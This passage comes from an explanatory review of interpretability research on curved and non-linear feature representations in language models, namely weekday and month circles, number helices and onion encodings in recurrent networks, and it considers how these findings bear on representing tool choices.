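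Here $\delta(b)$ fixes $b$ at zero, and the two distributions $p_1(a)\,\delta(b)$ and $p_2$ must not overlap. A feature is irreducible if it fails both tests under every rotation and shift.

The paper's example of a mixture is a one-hot encoding of dog breeds. Each breed has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for all others, so the breeds are the corners of a regular simplex. Because the beagle coordinate is zero for every other breed, we can split off "beagle" as a one-dimensional feature that is never active together with the other breeds, then do the same for each remaining breed. Fifteen tools on a simplex would likewise count as fifteen separate one-dimensional features, as the strong form of the hypothesis predicts.

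A continuous circle doesn't split in this way. A straight line passes through at most two of its points, so no share of the inputs lies in a single dimension. The two coordinates are also dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

Real data rarely fit either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they fit each one. Their separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other, across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a thin band around a flat space with one dimension fewer than the space the points occupy. If fifteen equally common options sit at the corners of a regular simplex, fourteen of them lie in one such flat space, so the mixture index is 93%. If they sit on a circle instead, the index is about 13%, because a line passes through at most two of them.

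Under the exact definition, however, even the weekdays are a mixture, because any two of the seven points lie on a line, which gives $w = 2/7$. The days would be strictly irreducible only if hidden states also filled the arcs between them.

### The search for circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These networks are designed for one-dimensional features, so they should represent a circular feature with many similar vectors. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar dictionary vectors into clusters, rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time, and looked for shapes in two-dimensional projections.

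"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. It found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining two measures of irreducibility. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters and found circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. On the circle of months, "winter" lay between December and January.

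Points that form a circle in a two-dimensional plot can still be the corners of a simplex, because the corners of a regular simplex form a regular polygon when viewed from a suitable angle. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much the points vary outside the plane of the plot. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that both also varied along the third, so calling them circles is a simplification.

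### Arithmetic with days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot solve the problems, so the arrangement can exist without this use.

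For Llama and Mistral, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the hidden state at the day's token to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the hidden state to Thursday's point in the plane that the map picks out, and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all prompts. They made 294 such changes for days and 1,584 for months. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about the other day, so a point in a plane was nearly enough to specify the day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

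Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. But the comparison was uneven, because replacing the components left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and the rest could still contain the original day. The result is therefore weak evidence that the circle describes the days better than the five dimensions do.

Using the sparse autoencoder's plane at layer 8 of Mistral also put the new answer ahead of the old one, by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the arithmetic prompts. Two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane left the two answers about level. The autoencoder's plane was apparently more stable across layers than the plane fitted to one set of prompts.

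Engels and colleagues also tested points that no day occupies, at 100 angles and up to twice the circle's radius from its centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, a pattern that a single direction could not produce.

The circle can still be decoded linearly, and their probe was itself a linear map. They agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat space, and they call it non-linear only because that space has more than one dimension. An earlier version of the paper had the broader title "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Lee and colleagues' definition also counts the weekday circle as linear.

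### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a line with several circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for the number $a$ as a weighted sum of $a$ itself and the pairs

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

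With one value of $T$, this is an ordinary helix. The circle with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ distinguishes odd from even numbers. The sine for $T = 2$ is zero for every whole number, so it adds no dimension. The helix therefore represents a hundred numbers in eight dimensions, while a simplex would need 99.

Several circles separate numbers much better than one. On a single circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, and the correct number scores only 0.002 higher than its neighbours. With all four circles, each of radius 1, the next-highest scores belong to the numbers ten higher and ten lower, and the gap grows to 0.19. The actual circles differ in size, but this example shows how a model can separate many options in few dimensions if the options have a regular structure.

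To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state of the first number, $a$, in an addition problem with the hidden state from another problem, or with an approximation of it. In GPT-J, at the best layer, the full state raised the logit of the corresponding answer by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, as many principal components as the helix has dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the helix probably isn't the model's complete representation of numbers.

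Llama-3.1-8B may also use the same features for arithmetic with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested it on questions such as which month is six months after August. The paper found that although the model represents the months in a circle, it first adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary addition, rather than the calendar's period of 12.

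This corrects a common reading of the earlier experiments. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), for example, describes models as solving these problems by rotating the circle. Engels and colleagues' intervention shows that later layers read the day or month from the circle, but not that they rotate it. They could instead look up a month's number there and add in some other way.

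### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also looked for states between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gave further evidence of continuity. It fitted a smooth curve through the seven days, and moving a late hidden state along the curve changed the model's output smoothly.

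Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested both findings, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the hidden state along the curve at layer 2 instead of near the output, the output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly in between. Close to the output, a gradual change in the hidden state leads almost directly to a gradual change in the logits, so smooth behaviour there is weak evidence about earlier layers. Part of the step pattern came from the logits of the day names, but a weaker version remained with those logits excluded.

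Early and late clock times also shifted a day only slightly, by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's representation up to halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the representation the same distance along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

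When a sentence gave two days equal weight, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state at the full stop stayed at the angle of one of the two days but moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. It did not fill the gap between their angles, as an average of the two days would have. But no day follows the full stop, so the model did not have to split its probability between the two days there, as it might between two tools just before naming one.

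Their results on ordinary web text are the most useful for thinking about tools. They took 16-token excerpts that ended in a day and replaced the day with each of the other six. Across contexts, states for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. The spread fell to 0.23 after they subtracted the average of the seven versions of each excerpt, because the context had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating their arrangement.

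This comparison is needed to decide whether a category has one affine subspace or a different set of directions in each region. For weekdays, the results are more consistent with one subspace whose position shifts with the context. But Gupta and colleagues measured only the two dimensions in which the circle was clearest, so the days could still vary with context in other dimensions. The same test would work for tools if the conversation stayed fixed and only the request changed.

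### Tokens stored at different magnitudes

Recurrent networks are a more serious exception. They read a sequence one token at a time and keep all the information they carry forward in a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 numbers.

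The smallest networks stored each symbol along the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. A one-dimensional example shows how it works. Let symbol A add a positive number and B a negative one, with sizes of 1 in the first position, 0.4 in the second and 0.16 in the third:

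| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

To repeat ABA, the network starts with 0.76, which is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 1 leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is B. Subtracting B's contribution leaves 0.16, so the last symbol is A. Each step depends on the symbol the network has just produced.

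A linear probe can read the first symbol from the sign of the stored number. It can't read the second, because it can use only one threshold, and no threshold classifies that symbol correctly in more than six of the eight sequences. Yet adding 0.8 to the stored number always changes the second symbol from B to A and leaves the others unchanged. The stored number therefore fits the formula of Elhage and colleagues, a weighted sum of features, even though a linear probe can't read every symbol from it.

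Csordás and colleagues first looked for linear representations in the trained networks by learning a rotation of the hidden state and searching for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They tested these subspaces by replacing their contents with those from another sequence. For the onion hypothesis, they learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new and old symbols' vectors to the hidden state.

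| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Intervention: subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

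The probe scores appear to count whole sequences, because guessing a single symbol would be right 3.3% of the time. A probe that scores 1% might therefore still decode one of the symbols, most likely the first. Probes with a hidden layer did little better, reaching 4% in the network with 64 numbers. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time reached 97%.

The smallest networks encode symbols by magnitude, larger ones encode pairs of symbols, and the largest use a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the available space, since separate directions for every symbol in every position would require about 300 directions, while an onion needs only 30. The scaled difference also works in the largest networks, so its success alone doesn't identify an onion. The smallest networks show evidence of an onion because the scaled difference works there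 and the linear interventions fail.

Size is only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 numbers, such a network solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe read its sequences with 89% accuracy, versus 1% for the ordinary network of the same size. Replacing the subspaces for pairs worked in 95% of cases. Their method can therefore find linear subspaces in a network this small.

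There are several reasons to doubt that language models store choices this way. A transformer keeps a hidden state for every earlier token, which it can read through attention, so it doesn't have to compress a sequence into one state. An onion representation also works only when the network retrieves its contents in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they point out that large language models have far more features than dimensions, which could create similar pressure to save space.

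Even if transformers did use onions, a single choice would not be an exception, because an onion that stores only one symbol is just a set of 30 directions, which a linear probe can read. The problem arises when several choices share one hidden state. For example, an assistant that had already settled on three tool calls in a row might store the second and third in a form that a linear probe misses, while the first remained readable.

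### Which categories should curve

Modell and colleagues offer a general account of curved representations. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. They assume that the cosine between the representations of two nearby values depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, so that it equals $g(d^2)$ for some decreasing function $g$. If the representations have length 1, the squared distance between them is

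$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in the feature, for both small steps and longer paths, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

Storing values along a curve instead of a straight line lets a weighted sum pick out the middle of the range. On a straight line, a weighted sum can only give a linear function of the value, which can't peak in the middle. If the model also stores the square of the value in a second dimension, a weighted sum can combine the two to produce that peak.

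For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve closely matched the calendar, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart, so distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years. Modell and colleagues then measured distance by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model, and got a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the simpler one didn't fit, so it needs testing on other models. For dates in a year, a circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97 in a text-embedding model, which turns whole texts into vectors. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) is Modell's follow-up on probing for such curves.

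For a set of separate options, the theory predicts only that each option has its own point. The arrangement of the points depends on the distances between the options. If every pair of options is equally far apart and the cosine between two points depends only on the distance between their options, all the cosines are equal and the points form a regular simplex.

The distances may come from word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects the other words around a month.

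A small calculation shows why the order of the options matters. Give seven options a co-occurrence score of 3 with themselves, and compare two patterns for the rest. In the first, the score falls to 2, 1 and 0 with distance around the week. In the second, it is 1 for every pair. If the word vectors reproduce these scores as dot products, their variance divides as follows:

| Pattern | First two dimensions | Next two | Last two |
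|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls with distance | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Same score for every pair | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The first pattern gives a slightly bent circle and the second a regular simplex, so one theory predicts both shapes, depending on whether the options have a cyclic order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. If the statistics stayed the same under any reordering of the options, the result would again be a regular simplex.

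The curved cases found so far fit this account. Days and months are cyclic, and years, numbers and the count of characters in a line are ordered. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters without choosing the topics and found only calendar features, which suggests the pattern is not only a result of researchers looking for shapes they expected. They acknowledge that their search would have missed shapes that don't show up in two dimensions.

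Tools have no natural order. A weather service does not lie between a calculator and a translator the way Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. There is therefore no comparable reason for the representations of tools to curve, and none of these studies identifies one. Some tools are also more alike than others. A calendar has more in common with an alarm than with a translator, so an uneven simplex with related tools closer together is more likely than a regular one.

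Other parts of a tool call have an order. The hour for an alarm is cyclic, an amount of money is a number, and a tool's place in the prompt is a position in a sequence. Positions in lists of facts already formed an unevenly spaced chain. Tools that differ only by degree, such as fifteen volume settings, might also lie on a curve. An experiment can confound these orders with the choice of tool. For example, if it always lists the tools in the same order, it could find a curve that comes from the list order.
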